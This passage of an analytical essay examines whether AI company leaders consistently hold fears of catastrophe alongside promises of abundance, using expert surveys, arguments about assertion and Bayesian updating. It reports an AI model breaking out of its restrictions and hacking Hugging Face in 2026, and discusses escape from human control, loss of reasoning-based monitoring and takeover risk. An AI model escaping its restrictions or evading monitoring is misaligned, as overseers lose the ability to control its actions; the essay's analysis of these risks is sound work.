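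His figures for economic growth show how wide the middle could be. He told Douthat that AI might raise growth in rich countries to "five, 10, 15" percent a year, and added that there is no science of calculating such numbers. An economy roughly quadruples in a decade at 15%, but grows by only 63% at 5%, which would be very good but would hardly end want. Even growth of about 10% a year in 1960s Japan did not free people there from having to work.

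Growth could also be fast and badly shared. If output quadrupled but most of the gain went to the owners of data centers, the result would be neither abundance nor catastrophe. Amodei has said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, and he told Douthat that growth might become easy and distribution hard. In September 2025, Axios reported Anthropic data suggesting that AI could widen existing inequalities, because richer countries and more skilled people were more likely to benefit. A government could tax the winners and share the money, but whether it did would depend on politics rather than on how capable AI became.

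Amodei's 10% to 25% also covered disasters from which people recover. Suppose these account for 10 of the forecaster's 25 percentage points for catastrophe, and that they leave the world roughly ordinary. Her forecast becomes 15% for lasting catastrophe, 25% for the middle and 60% for abundance. It now has one peak, at abundance, rather than two, with a frightening tail. She can still warn of catastrophe and promise abundance, but she can't say that the future will be either wonderful or terrible.

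A disaster might also lead governments to restrict AI for decades, as accidents helped to hold back nuclear power. People would then get few of the benefits and avoid many of the dangers. Amodei doubts that the world would agree to stop building more powerful models, because he estimates their commercial value in the tens of trillions of dollars and thinks they could decide which country is the leading military power. But a visible catastrophe might make governments more willing to agree, and he presumably wasn't assuming one.

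Finally, people may disagree about which peak an outcome belongs to. The title *Machines of Loving Grace* comes from a poem by Richard Brautigan, in which people are free of their labors and "all watched over" by benevolent machines. Douthat read the ending aloud and said it sounded like a dystopia to him. Amodei replied that the poem has several interpretations, including a reconnection with nature, and that he knew it was ambiguous when he chose it. The forecaster's score of 95 also depends on her own values. Someone who cares most about humans staying in charge might give the same comfortable world a 20 and consider it a catastrophe.

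Defenders of the two-peaked forecast can answer many of these points by taking a longer view. Slow adoption delays abundance without preventing it, and a society that shares its gains badly in 2035 may share them better in 2060. This reply is fair for a forecast about the next century, but much weaker for the leaders' actual promises, which have dates. Altman wrote about the 2030s, and Amodei's aggressive timetable for medicine runs from about 2031 to 2036. Clinical trials, cautious banks and unhelpful legislatures could easily delay the gains beyond those dates. A forecast with little probability between the two extremes is therefore plausible for the long run but rather doubtful for 2036.

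### Researchers who expect both extremes

Surveys can help show whether this combination of views is peculiar to people who run AI companies. The most useful is the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Grace and colleagues received answers from 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues, about 15% of those they contacted. In one question, they asked respondents to assume that machines will at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

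Of the respondents, 68.3% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Among these net optimists, 48.4% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 58.6% of net pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Across the whole sample, 64% put some probability on both extremes. Most of these people don't run AI companies, so holding both this hope and this fear is evidently normal in the field, and it would be odd to treat it as a sign of dishonesty when Amodei does so.

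The survey gives less support to the claim that middling outcomes are unlikely. A researcher who answers 10% extremely good, 25% good, 40% neutral, 20% bad and 5% extremely bad belongs to the 64%, yet her forecast has a single peak, at neutral. The average probability of an extremely bad outcome was only 9%, and the median was 5%. Respondents had also become slightly less extreme since the previous round in 2022, when the average was 14%. And because respondents had to assume that very capable machines exist, their answers exclude the easiest route to an ordinary future, which is that nobody builds them.

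*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports an earlier survey that includes figures for the middle outcomes. Machine-learning researchers who answered in 2019 gave an average probability of 18% to a "more or less neutral" outcome, 16% to one that was bad on balance and 7% to an extremely bad one, which leaves 59% for good or extremely good outcomes. The 18% isn't comparable to the 15% for an ordinary future in the worked example, because much of that ordinary future would count as "on balance good" or "on balance bad" in the survey. The paper also found that 11% of respondents gave zero probability to a neutral or bad outcome, and suggested that they might be overconfident.

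Bostrom and another philosopher, Vincent Müller, had asked experts a similar question in 2012 and 2013. Their paper, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025 online reissue), reports a 31% probability that developing superintelligence turns out bad or extremely bad for humanity. Worry on this scale was therefore common among the experts they asked, years before companies were selling chatbots. The median of 10% in the latest AI Impacts survey suggests that the fear hasn't faded since.

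All of these percentages are uncertain. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how they were asked. Estimates were much lower when the question included example odds of other unlikely events. Some of the researchers who wrote 5% for an extremely bad outcome might have written far less after reading the odds of a lightning strike. The finding that many people see some chance of both extremes is more reliable than any particular share above 5%.

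### How little consistency proves

This kind of consistency is very easy to achieve. Any probabilities of catastrophe and abundance can belong to one forecast if they add up to no more than 100%. An astrologer who tells a client that he has a 30% chance of ruin and a 70% chance of riches is consistent, but the client still has no good reason to believe him. Conditional promises make consistency even easier, because a speaker who promises abundance "if we get this right" can leave out the probability of getting it right. Altman gives no percentages, so anyone who wants to defend him can choose numbers that add up.

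The defence therefore answers the charge that nobody could sincerely believe both things. It gives no reason to think that the chance of catastrophe is near 25% or that abundance is likely, since a forecast can be consistent and still be wrong about both. It also doesn't settle whether someone with such a forecast should be building the technology.

The two-peaked forecast has one advantage over a bare p(doom), because events can count heavily against it. If we survive until 2036, we will learn little about whether the risk was 1% or 10%, but we would learn much more from finding life still ordinary. Suppose the forecaster's 15% chance of an ordinary future is for that year, and a skeptic puts the chance at 80%. If life in 2036 looks much as it does now, with cancer still common and most people still working for a living, the evidence will favor the skeptic by more than five to one.

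## The case that the statements contradict each other

Someone can fear catastrophe and expect abundance without contradiction if they forecast that AI will probably turn out either very badly or very well. Critics of the AI leaders reply that the leaders' statements don't fit that forecast or any other.

### Clever enough to cure cancer, but not to escape

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, made one such argument in *TIME* in 2025. She told Pillay it was odd for leaders to think AI "so brilliant that it will solve the world's problems", using solutions nobody had thought of, but not brilliant enough to escape the controls people had thought of. In steps, the argument runs:

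1. The promised abundance requires AI that finds solutions no human has thought of.
2. AI that can do this can also find a way around any restraint humans have thought of.
3. The leaders promise abundance on the assumption that people will keep such AI under control.
4. So they assume that AI will outwit us in the laboratory but fail to outwit us anywhere else.

A leader could avoid the first step by promising abundance from narrower tools, such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Amodei can't, because the AI he described in *Machines of Loving Grace* is a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments and carries them out by controlling robots or telling humans what to do. He insisted that he did not mean a tool for analyzing data.

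Amodei also accepts that such AI could break free, but in *The Adolescence of Technology* he distinguishes being able to do something from being disposed to do it. A locksmith can get into any of his neighbors' houses, but they sleep soundly because he has no wish to rob them. The leaders therefore only have to assume that AI won't try to outwit us, even if it could. Amodei calls whether it would try the "key question".

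This answers the charge of contradiction, but people know less about an AI's dispositions than the neighbors know about those of a locksmith they have known for years. Amodei concedes that training an AI system is "more an art than a science", and that models behave differently in different circumstances, so testing might miss a dangerous disposition. He doesn't think rebellion is inevitable, because models learn a wide range of humanlike personalities from their training text, rather than one goal that they pursue at any cost. But he can imagine a model deciding to exterminate people because they eat animals, or concluding that it is in a video game and has to defeat all the other players. His promise of abundance depends on AI having safe dispositions, which is still uncertain.

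The distinction does not help a leader who plans to contain AI rather than align it. Altman has also weakened the distinction. NDTV Profit reports that he and Brockman argued in their essay of 30 November 2026 that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control, because people might not understand what it was doing. Good dispositions would then not be enough. They propose limiting how much smarter than people superintelligence may become, while continuing to build smarter AI in the meantime. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives human empowerment as the reason for both the limits and the continued building. By proposing limits, Altman and Brockman concede most of Mitchell's point about capability. Altman calls the limits a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot, so nobody can yet say whether AI that stayed within them would be smart enough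 to deliver the abundance he promised in 2025.

The same *TIME* article quotes Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI. He fears that some leaders are "falling prey to wishful thinking" when they expect to control superintelligence. If he is right, those leaders are mistaken, but they haven't contradicted themselves.

### Saying that abundance "will" come

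Philosophers disagree about what entitles a person to state something flatly. Timothy Williamson's *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) gives an influential answer, that you should assert only what you know. A standard argument for this rule uses a lottery. Suppose a friend holds one of a million tickets, and the draw has taken place but neither of you has heard the result. It would be odd to tell her "your ticket lost", even though the chance that you are right is 99.9999%. She could fairly ask how you knew, and you would have to say instead that it almost certainly lost.

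Applied to AI, the argument is:

1. Saying that abundance will come presents it as something the speaker knows.
2. Nobody who gives a 25% chance to a catastrophe that would prevent abundance knows that abundance will come.
3. Some leaders give catastrophe that chance and also say that abundance will come.
4. So they present as known something that, by their own account, they don't know.

Williamson's rule may be too strict for predictions. People say "the shop will open at nine" without ruling out that the owner is ill. The philosopher Matthew Weiner argued in 2005 that an experienced naval captain can properly say that the French will wait until nightfall to attack, even if he doesn't strictly know it. But a 25% chance of catastrophe is 250,000 times the chance of being wrong in the lottery case. An engineer who says "the bridge will hold" while privately giving it a one-in-four chance of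 collapse misleads anyone who then drives onto it, whichever rule is correct.

Critics have a harder time finding one leader who has both put a percentage on the risk of catastrophe and promised abundance unconditionally. Amodei gave the 25% figure, but his promises are mostly conditional, while Altman made the unconditional promise but has never given a percentage. Altman is still open to the charge of contradiction, because in September 2026 he said he did not know how anyone could arrive at a figure for the risk of extinction. If he can't say how likely extinction is, he can hardly know that it won't happen.

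The leaders' defenders can answer that everyone understands the condition, or that the speaker stated it once at the start and needn't keep repeating it. Ordinary language does work like this. If I say "If it snows tonight, the school will close. The children will build snowmen", I haven't predicted snowmen whatever the weather. (Linguists call this modal subordination.)

Amodei has a good defence, which is that his promises are conditional. *Machines of Loving Grace* starts with an "if" that applies even to its unqualified predictions, such as that weight, physical appearance and reproduction "will be fully under people's control". He repeats the "if" near the end, where he adds that he doesn't know whether the world he describes is realistic. He also calls growth of 20% a year in poor countries "a dream scenario, not what happens by default".

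Saying that the promises are conditional is a poor defence of Altman's *The Gentle Singularity*, which has no "if" at the start. Readers learn only late in the post that alignment still has to be solved, when it appears as the first item in a plan. After presenting the plan, Altman wrote that "most of the path in front of us is now lit". That could be true of the path to building superintelligence even with alignment unsolved, though it would not be reassuring. If he meant the path to a good outcome, the claim is hard to reconcile with a plan whose first step nobody has completed.

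Some readers didn't supply the missing condition. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) took the post's central thesis to be that AI is "all upside". That is unfair, since Altman mentioned "serious challenges", the loss of whole classes of jobs, and the damage that a small misalignment could do across hundreds of millions of users. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the better criticism that Altman was trying to persuade people everything would be fine when, in Mowshowitz's view, it won't be by default.

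Altman's company had already shown how to promise abundance without contradicting its warnings. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, says that artificial general intelligence "could" help to increase abundance "if" people create it successfully. The same document commits the company to operating as if the risks were existential.

Altman made another unqualified prediction in September 2026, when he explained what he meant by pacing AI development. "Progress has been rapid and will continue to be," he wrote, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. That month he also told the United Nations Security Council that developers should not train AI systems unless they can make a strong case that the systems will stay under human control, as reported in The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says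 OpenAIs Sam Altman*. If he means that, rapid progress will continue only as long as developers can make such a case, and he doesn't know that they can.

### A prophet who dislikes prophets

Another criticism is about how the leaders present themselves. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) of Columbia University compares two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's "The Intelligence Age" and Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace". Barkett treats both as "sociotechnical imaginaries", a term from the social study of science for shared public visions of a desirable future that technology makes possible. Barkett uses critical discourse analysis, which involves reading a text closely for what its wording achieves, what it leaves out, and whose authority it supports.

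Barkett finds the same four moves in both essays. The authors disown prophecy and then engage in it, which Barkett calls "self-exemption". They present AI as the next stage of history, they mention risks without letting them change the forecast, and they make their companies seem indispensable without discussing commercial interests. The argument about self-exemption is the one that bears most directly on consistency:

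1. Amodei condemns leaders who talk about AI like prophets.
2. *Machines of Loving Grace* is itself prophecy.
3. So Amodei does what he condemns.

Amodei said something close to the first of these. He usually kept quiet about the benefits, partly because he disliked hearing company leaders talk as if they alone had to bring the future about, "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", and partly because he thought a science-fiction tone makes people take the subject less seriously. He wrote the essay anyway because he thought people needed something to fight for: "Fear is one kind of motivator, but it's not enough." In 2026 he added that, oddly, neither the people who want to speed AI up nor the people who worry about its safety had offered anything inspiring.

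The argument is weak where it claims that Amodei's essay is the kind of prophecy he condemned. He had objected to leaders who cast themselves as saviors and who describe practical goals in religious terms. He had not objected to big predictions, and he called his own "radical". He thought the good future would take enormous effort from many people, and he ended by offering himself and his readers "some small role" in it. Barkett replies that the rest of the essay cancels out this modesty, and that reply has some merit. Amodei calls his vision "a thing of transcendent beauty" and expects that many people who see it come true will be "literally moved to tears", which is fairly close to the religious tone he wanted to avoid. He also discusses a science-fiction novel by Iain M. Banks, and admits in a footnote that he is breaking his own rule.

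Barkett proposes a sensible test for whether an author's doubts are more than decoration. They should narrow the later claims or introduce real alternatives. Barkett thinks Amodei's opening section does neither, but other parts of the essay pass the test. Amodei is less confident about economic growth than about medicine, and less confident still about politics. He sees no strong reason to think AI will favor democracy and peace, and he describes the triumph of liberal democracy as "perhaps not even likely". Barkett treats "eternal 1991", Amodei's phrase for a world in which democracies keep the upper hand, as a forecast of permanent victory. Amodei wrote only that his preferred strategy "could optimistically lead to" it. Barkett also quotes Amodei as calling prophetic thinking "quasi-religious", a word that doesn't appear in the essay. (He used it fifteen months later, to criticize the way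 some people think about AI risks.)

The argument is weaker against Altman. To show that Altman exempts himself, Barkett quotes him conceding that the Intelligence Age "will not be an entirely positive story". Altman admits a risk there, but he doesn't deny that he is making prophecies.

Barkett acknowledges the method's limits. It covers two texts and provides no evidence about how readers responded to them. Imitation or shared market pressures might explain part of the resemblance, and no third company is in quite the same position to serve as a comparison. Barkett also says that the gap between Amodei's preface and the rest of his essay is not evidence of bad faith, and attributes it largely to the position of people who run such companies. If that's right, the essay is weak evidence of what Amodei believes, because someone else in his job might have written much the same thing. Even if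 the charge of self-exemption is entirely correct and Amodei broke his own rules about how to write, that doesn't show that his probabilities conflict.

### Five pairs of statements

Pairs of statements made at about the same time are a more direct test, because the speaker had little time to change his mind. In the table below, two statements are contradictory if they can't both be true, and strained if they are consistent only under an assumption the speaker didn't state. Hassabis isn't included because he made his warning and his promise two years apart.

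| Speaker | One statement | Another statement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 16 May 2023: the benefits of the tools OpenAI has deployed so far "vastly outweigh the risks" | 30 May 2023: signs the 2023 statement on extinction risk | Compatible |
| Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI | May 2024: there is "no proven playbook" for the path to artificial general intelligence | Same statement: "it'll be possible to deliver them safely", about more capable future systems | Strained |
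| Elon Musk, xAI | February 2025: a 20% chance of human annihilation | July 2025: AI will "most likely" be good | Compatible |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | February 2025: "The biggest risk could be missing out" | 2025, podcast: the underlying risk is "actually pretty high" | Strained |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2026: nothing in his essay should convey "certainty or even likelihood" | Same essay: "our odds are good" | Contradictory as worded |

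When Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the benefits vastly outweigh the risks, he was talking about existing tools, as Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing makes clear. This may look like the worst of these contradictions because he signed a warning about extinction two weeks later, but that warning was about what might come later. A claim that the benefits of all future AI vastly outweigh the risks would have been harder to reconcile with it. Altman also told the senators that government intervention would be "critical" to reduce the risks of increasingly powerful models. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause*, which is hostile to him, notes that he told a Senate hearing that year that the technology could go "quite wrong".

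The 2024 statement was a reply to Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's team working on how to control superintelligent AI and had just resigned, complaining that safety was being treated as secondary. Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* reproduces much of the reply. Altman and Brockman said that safe delivery would take "an enormous amount of foundational work", including solutions to hard problems such as supervising AI on tasks that people struggle to check. Someone can believe a problem is solvable before anyone has solved it, but they should have a reason, and Altman and Brockman didn't give one. In their favor, they prefaced the claim with "we think" and said they would accept delays to releases if safety required them.

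Musk's two remarks fit easily, since a 20% chance of annihilation leaves up to 80% for good outcomes.

Pichai's statements are harder to reconcile. If the risk of doom is high, it is hard to see how missing out on AI could be a bigger risk. His position would be coherent if "underlying" meant the danger before anyone acts to reduce it, and if he expects people to act. The remaining danger might then be small enough for missing out to matter more. "Could be" gives him some more room, but his audience in Paris in February heard only about the risk of missing out.

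Amodei's disclaimer is too broad, because he does convey likelihoods in the same essay. He gives "a strong chance" that powerful AI could arrive very soon, and calls misalignment "a real risk with a measurable probability". He could fix this contradiction by rewriting one sentence, and it has nothing to do with whether he can both fear AI and hope for great things from it. He is consistent on that question. He warns of "existential danger" and says the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully. Both can be true, since odds of three to one would be good but still leave a one-in-four chance of disaster.

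## The case that the leaders changed their minds

Altman gave his starkest warning in 2015 and his grandest promise in 2025. The most charitable explanation is that he learned something in between. This explanation holds only if he really changed his beliefs, and did so because of evidence.

The usual account is that AI leaders became less fearful and more hopeful as their companies grew. Lovely wrote in January 2024 that Altman had "changed his public tune" as OpenAI came closer to making a profit, and later noticed a "sunnier perspective" in Amodei too. Both men have since sounded more alarmed, so whether the account holds depends on when they made each statement.

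### Altman's statements in order

| Date | Occasion | Altman on the danger |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Personal blog | Superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat" to humanity's existence |
| January 2023 | Question from an audience | The worst case is "lights out for all of us" |
| November 2023 | Interview shortly before OpenAI's board fired him | "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct" |
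| February 2024 | World Governments Summit, Dubai | He worries about "very subtle societal misalignments" |
| December 2024 | DealBook Summit, New York | Human-level AI will come sooner than most people think and "matter much less" |
| June 2025 | *The Gentle Singularity* | The change will feel "impressive but manageable" |
| July 2026 | *Relentless*, a YouTube show | AI authoritarianism is the biggest current risk |
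| 14 September 2026 | Posts on X | "We could lose control of the future to AI" |
| 30 November 2026 | Essay with Greg Brockman | Even perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control |

The softening in 2023 was uneven. When senators asked Altman under oath that May about the worst that could happen, he left out extinction, according to Lovely. Two weeks later he signed the statement on extinction risk, so the omission can't mean he had stopped believing in that risk. By November he thought humanity was heading towards "the best world ever". Lovely quotes no reason for the change.

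In Dubai the following February, he said he feared that AI might derail society from the inside without anyone intending harm, and that killer robots were not his main worry (Fortune, 2024). Believing in this danger gives no reason to stop believing in the different one he described in 2015.

Altman argued in December 2024 that human-level AI could arrive while "the world goes on mostly the same way", with a faster-growing economy, and that a long stretch would follow before superintelligence. Many of the safety concerns that OpenAI and others had raised would therefore arise later than people expected. In the CNN analysis *Sam Altman, AI's biggest star, sure hopes someone figures out how not*, Morrow summed up his message as "Don't worry, the nerds are on it." But the argument only postpones the danger he warned about in 2015, which was from superhuman machines.

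He came closer to withdrawing it on Fox News that month. When the interviewer asked about a tool that decides to take over, Altman replied that the internet and society are already smarter than any one person, and that people know how to deal with such things as long as the playing field stays reasonably level. The comparison is weak. His 2015 post was about machines that pursue goals, but the internet doesn't pursue one, and society consists of people, who can refuse to go along with a bad plan.

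In July 2025 he appealed to history instead, telling the podcaster Theo Von that people have always found "a way to put ourselves at the center of the story" (Fortune, 2025). That may well be true, but every example comes from a world in which humans were the most intelligent beings.

Altman's warnings returned gradually in 2026. The Executive Brief's *Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki warn* quotes a June post in which Altman and Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that automating everything "would be dangerous". According to a Chinese summary of the *Relentless* interview released on 26 July, *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (茄子, 2026), his main worry was that a small group of people or companies would control AI, and he argued that trading freedom for safety has always been a net loss in the long run. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reports the same main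 worry from an August podcast, although TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* adds that he was concerned about AI escaping human control.

On 3 September, Altman still sounded fairly calm. "It has all gone quite well so far," he said in Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), adding that it had gone better than people had expected. He thought the challenge would get harder as models improved, but that the tools for meeting it had improved too. Eleven days later, he posted that AI progress could go "very badly" in two ways (Scribner, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*, 2026). He now put loss of control first and concentration of power second, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Shares 2 Ways AI Progress Could Go Very*.

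Insider.gr's *Νέο «καμπανάκι» Άλτμαν για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that shortly before those posts, Altman described the risk of extinction as quite serious. In July he had called it "very low". Both descriptions may reflect the same belief, because a 2% chance of killing everyone would be both very low and quite serious. His emphasis changed a great deal over the summer, but we can't tell how much his estimate changed because he gives no percentages.

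### The essay of November 2026

Altman and Brockman previewed their argument on 18 November at the *New York Times* DealBook Summit, where Altman had played down human-level AI two years earlier. InternetUA's *Небезпечна ідея. Сем Альтман виступив проти передавання контролю над майбутнім ШІ* (2026) reports that some people in Silicon Valley now discuss letting AI gradually take over decisions in large industries and institutions. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports that Altman said he and Brockman thought handing over control was a "terrible idea", and that it could happen by accident or by design. He also said treating the next four years like the last four "would be very bad", according to Business Today.

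Their essay appeared on 30 November, four years to the day after ChatGPT. In it, OpenAI considers AI from commercial, national and human points of view. Competition drives progress and gives people choice, and countries increasingly see the most capable systems as vital to their security. The reason for limits is that people should keep their freedom and their control over the future. The essay proposes two principles:

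- Limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, which developers could relax as safety methods earn more confidence.
- A series of capability thresholds, each of which a developer may pass only after showing that its safeguards are good enough.

Such thresholds need a measure of capability. According to NDTV Profit, the company's most promising candidate is perplexity, which it would use alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is, on average, equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely words. Lower scores are better. But developers train models further after they have learned to predict text, and this can make a model much better at long tasks without improving its perplexity. A limit based on perplexity alone could therefore miss a dangerous gain.

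Passing the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor the model. The two men have a fairly specific reason to worry about this more than they used to. Researchers currently check models partly by reading the reasoning the models write out while solving a problem. Brockman said at DealBook that more advanced models may do more of their computation without writing it down, which would make this check less useful.

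The essay also describes a different danger from the one in Altman's 2015 post, where a machine destroyed people while pursuing some other goal. In the essay, even a machine with exactly the goals its makers intended could get out of control, so solving alignment, the first step in the plan he published in June 2025, wouldn't be enough.

The leaders' views on stopping also seem to have changed since 2023. That year Altman, Brockman and OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* that they were building the technology partly because they expected it to make the world much better, and that stopping it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult", as quoted in The Independent's *ChatGPT creator says AI 'superintelligence' is impossible to stop*. By November 2026, according to NDTV Profit, the company preferred no superintelligence to one that people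 can't control, and thought every leading lab should be willing to promise the same. A company can refuse to take part even if it believes the world won't stop, but asking every leading lab for the same promise makes sense only if stopping is less hopeless than it seemed in 2023. The later essay, as reported, doesn't explain why it would be.

Altman acknowledged that his attitude had changed. He wrote that wanting limits was "not a natural position for me", because he loves technological acceleration. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) describes a separate post in which he said he was excited about the next four years but had more reservations than before.

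### Amodei and Musk

Amodei's refusal to give a p(doom) in November 2024 is weak evidence that he had retreated from the 10% to 25% he gave the year before. The rest of his answer was about policy. He said developers should "measure for risks as they come up", with methods that disturb the economic gains as little as possible, and that "the last thing we wanna do is slow down". He gave no sign that he now thought catastrophe less likely, and ten months later he put the chance at 25%.

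On 12 September 2026 he did call for a slowdown, asking AI companies to improve their models less quickly. Fakti.bg's *Two major threats to the development of artificial intelligence* quotes his estimate that a coordinated delay could add "one to two years" before models reach critical levels. Insider.gr reports that he wanted this because recent months had convinced him that spending on safety wasn't enough, and that prevention needed time to catch up with capabilities. In the sequel on 30 November, which also announced a delay to a new model, he wrote that "everything is happening faster", according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*.

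Amodei's is the clearest change of mind in the record. He said at the time that his view had changed, and explained when and why. He had changed his view of the right speed for AI development. Someone who has put the risk at 25% all along can decide to slow down after learning that there is less time left to reduce it.

Musk's view of the danger has barely changed. In August 2014 he wrote on Twitter that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and that October he told an audience at MIT that by building it "we are summoning the demon". Lovely quotes a passage from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* about a dinner at Zuckerberg's house, where Facebook's researchers tried to reassure Musk by pointing out that DeepMind's programs could win at Pong but were useless outside games. Musk answered that AI was improving so quickly that it could go from harmless to dangerous before anyone realized.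 "I genuinely believe this is dangerous," he told them, though nobody at the table could be sure whether he meant it.

Elon Musk changed his mind about building advanced AI, or at least changed his conduct. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling on AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He had incorporated xAI earlier that month and announced it in July. He said he would pause advanced AI if he could but didn't think a pause was realistic, so he would try to build a safer kind. He argued that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would probably keep humans around because they are interesting.

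Altman gave a less flattering account of why people leave to start rival labs when an interviewer asked him in November 2026 about Musk, Amodei and two others. He said many people come to trust only themselves to build AI because the stakes are so high. Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026) notes that Altman named nobody. If Altman's account fits Musk, then Musk founded xAI because of his fear, so founding it doesn't show that the fear had faded. In September 2026 Musk agreed with Amodei's call to slow down.

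### What it takes to move from 20% to 5%

Suppose a leader starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that superintelligence will end in catastrophe, and ten years later she says 5%. (The figures are invented.) Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how strong her evidence should be. It is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if catastrophe is coming) ÷ P(evidence if it isn't)

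A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, and a 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. To go from 20% to 5%, she needs to have seen evidence that is 4.75 times (19 ÷ 4) as likely in a world heading for safety as in one heading for catastrophe. If that evidence was certain to appear in the safe world, it should have had only about a 21% chance of appearing in the dangerous one.

The good behavior of chatbots is too weak as evidence to justify a large change of mind. A man who has raised a tiger cub for three months can report that it has never hurt anyone, but a cub is too small to kill him even if it will grow into a man-eater. Similarly, a weak AI system will probably do no great harm whether or not its successors would. Suppose the chance of a quiet few years was 95% if later systems will be safe and 90% if they will be dangerous. A leader who had put the chance of catastrophe at 20% should then lower it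 to about 19%.

She would need around 29 independent pieces of evidence of that strength to reach 5%. A billion polite conversations don't count as a billion independent pieces, because they all come from a few similar models, none of them powerful enough to take over. Musk made roughly this point about Pong.

Some evidence about weak systems is more informative. In 2015, people could reasonably fear that a powerful machine would misunderstand what they wanted. Language models turned out to be rather good at understanding ordinary requests, which a pessimist might not have predicted. If that result was twice as likely in a world where AI is safe as in one where it leads to catastrophe, the leader should lower her estimate of catastrophe from 20% to 11%. She shouldn't lower it much further, because a system can understand what people want without being disposed to do it.

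Anyone who treats good behavior as strong evidence of safety has to treat bad behavior as strong evidence of danger. To justify the whole fall to 5%, the leader might say that good behavior had a 95% chance in the safe world and a 20% chance in the dangerous one. Misbehavior then had a 5% chance in the safe world and an 80% chance in the dangerous one, which makes it 16 times as likely if catastrophe is coming. One serious incident should raise her estimate from 5% to about 46%. With the more cautious figures of 95% and 90%, the same incident raises it from 19% to 32%. In both cases, one incident leaves her estimate higher than it was before the years of good behavior.

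### Whether the evidence explains the moves

OpenAI had such a surprise in the summer of 2026, when one of its models broke out of its restrictions and hacked Hugging Face. Brockman said the company responded by pausing a quarter of its production engineering projects to work on security. An honest forecaster could therefore have become much more worried that summer. But Altman later told Axios, on 3 September, that everything had gone quite well, which suggests he didn't treat the breach as strong evidence of danger. His June post about automation came before the breach.

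On 14 September, Altman gave faster progress as his reason. ETV Bharat's *Sam Altman Warns Of Dystopian Results If AI Used To Impress Worldview* (2026) quotes him as saying that the "trajectory of progress has steepened". This fits well with his argument of December 2024 that a long, gradual approach to superintelligence was a reason for calm because it would give people time to fix faults. By that reasoning, a shorter approach is a reason for alarm. Amodei gave nearly the same explanation.

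But Altman had already predicted rapid progress. In June 2025 he wrote that the singularity had begun and that AI might soon let researchers do a decade's work in a year. Progress he expected should hardly have changed his mind. So it must have been even faster than he expected, or less manageable, and he hasn't said which. The monitoring problem Brockman described is a better explanation, because it is one way that progress turned out to be less manageable.

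Other people who follow AI closely became more worried at about the same time. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #194* that many of them revised their forecasts in November 2026, after METR, a research group that tests AI systems, published a report on how much AI is speeding up AI research. The researcher Paul Christiano now saw a "material risk" of an AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz thought people had revised too much, partly because they had revised too little before. METR's report came out too late to explain what Altman and Amodei wrote in September, but it makes their reason more believable.

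Altman's earlier optimism is harder to justify. Apart from the good behavior of existing systems, his main evidence was that AI had disrupted society less than people had feared. In the simple model in which alignment works like a switch, slow disruption is mostly evidence that AI is less powerful than expected, which lowers the chances of both extremes. The forecaster who put catastrophe at 25%, abundance at 60% and an ordinary future at 15% might raise the ordinary future to 50%. Catastrophe would then fall to about 15% and abundance to about 35%. Altman instead feared catastrophe less and promised more abundance, a change that requires evidence that alignment is going well.

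He could reply that a gradual arrival is such evidence, since each generation of models gives developers practice for the next. That is reasonable, and may be what he meant when he told Axios that "we have risen to this challenge all along the way". But it doesn't justify his confidence in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT came out, when developers had practiced on very few generations of widely used models.

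People can also demand too big a change of mind. Mowshowitz expects critics to declare the pessimists discredited if nothing terrible happens in 2027, and he compares this to the 2016 American presidential election. The forecaster Nate Silver gave Hillary Clinton about a 71% chance of winning, while some others gave her 99%. If she had won, that would have been only weak evidence for the higher forecasts, which made a win just 1.4 times as likely (0.99 ÷ 0.71). For the same reason, a leader who warned of catastrophe in 2015 didn't have to switch to a cheerful forecast merely because nothing terrible had happened by 2025.

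In *Our principles*, OpenAI promises to be transparent about "when, how, and why" its operating principles change. The promise doesn't cover Altman's personal beliefs, but it is a sensible standard for them. He came fairly close to meeting it in the autumn of 2026, but not in the remarks Lovely quotes from November 2023.

### Who fits the story of a drift from fear to hope

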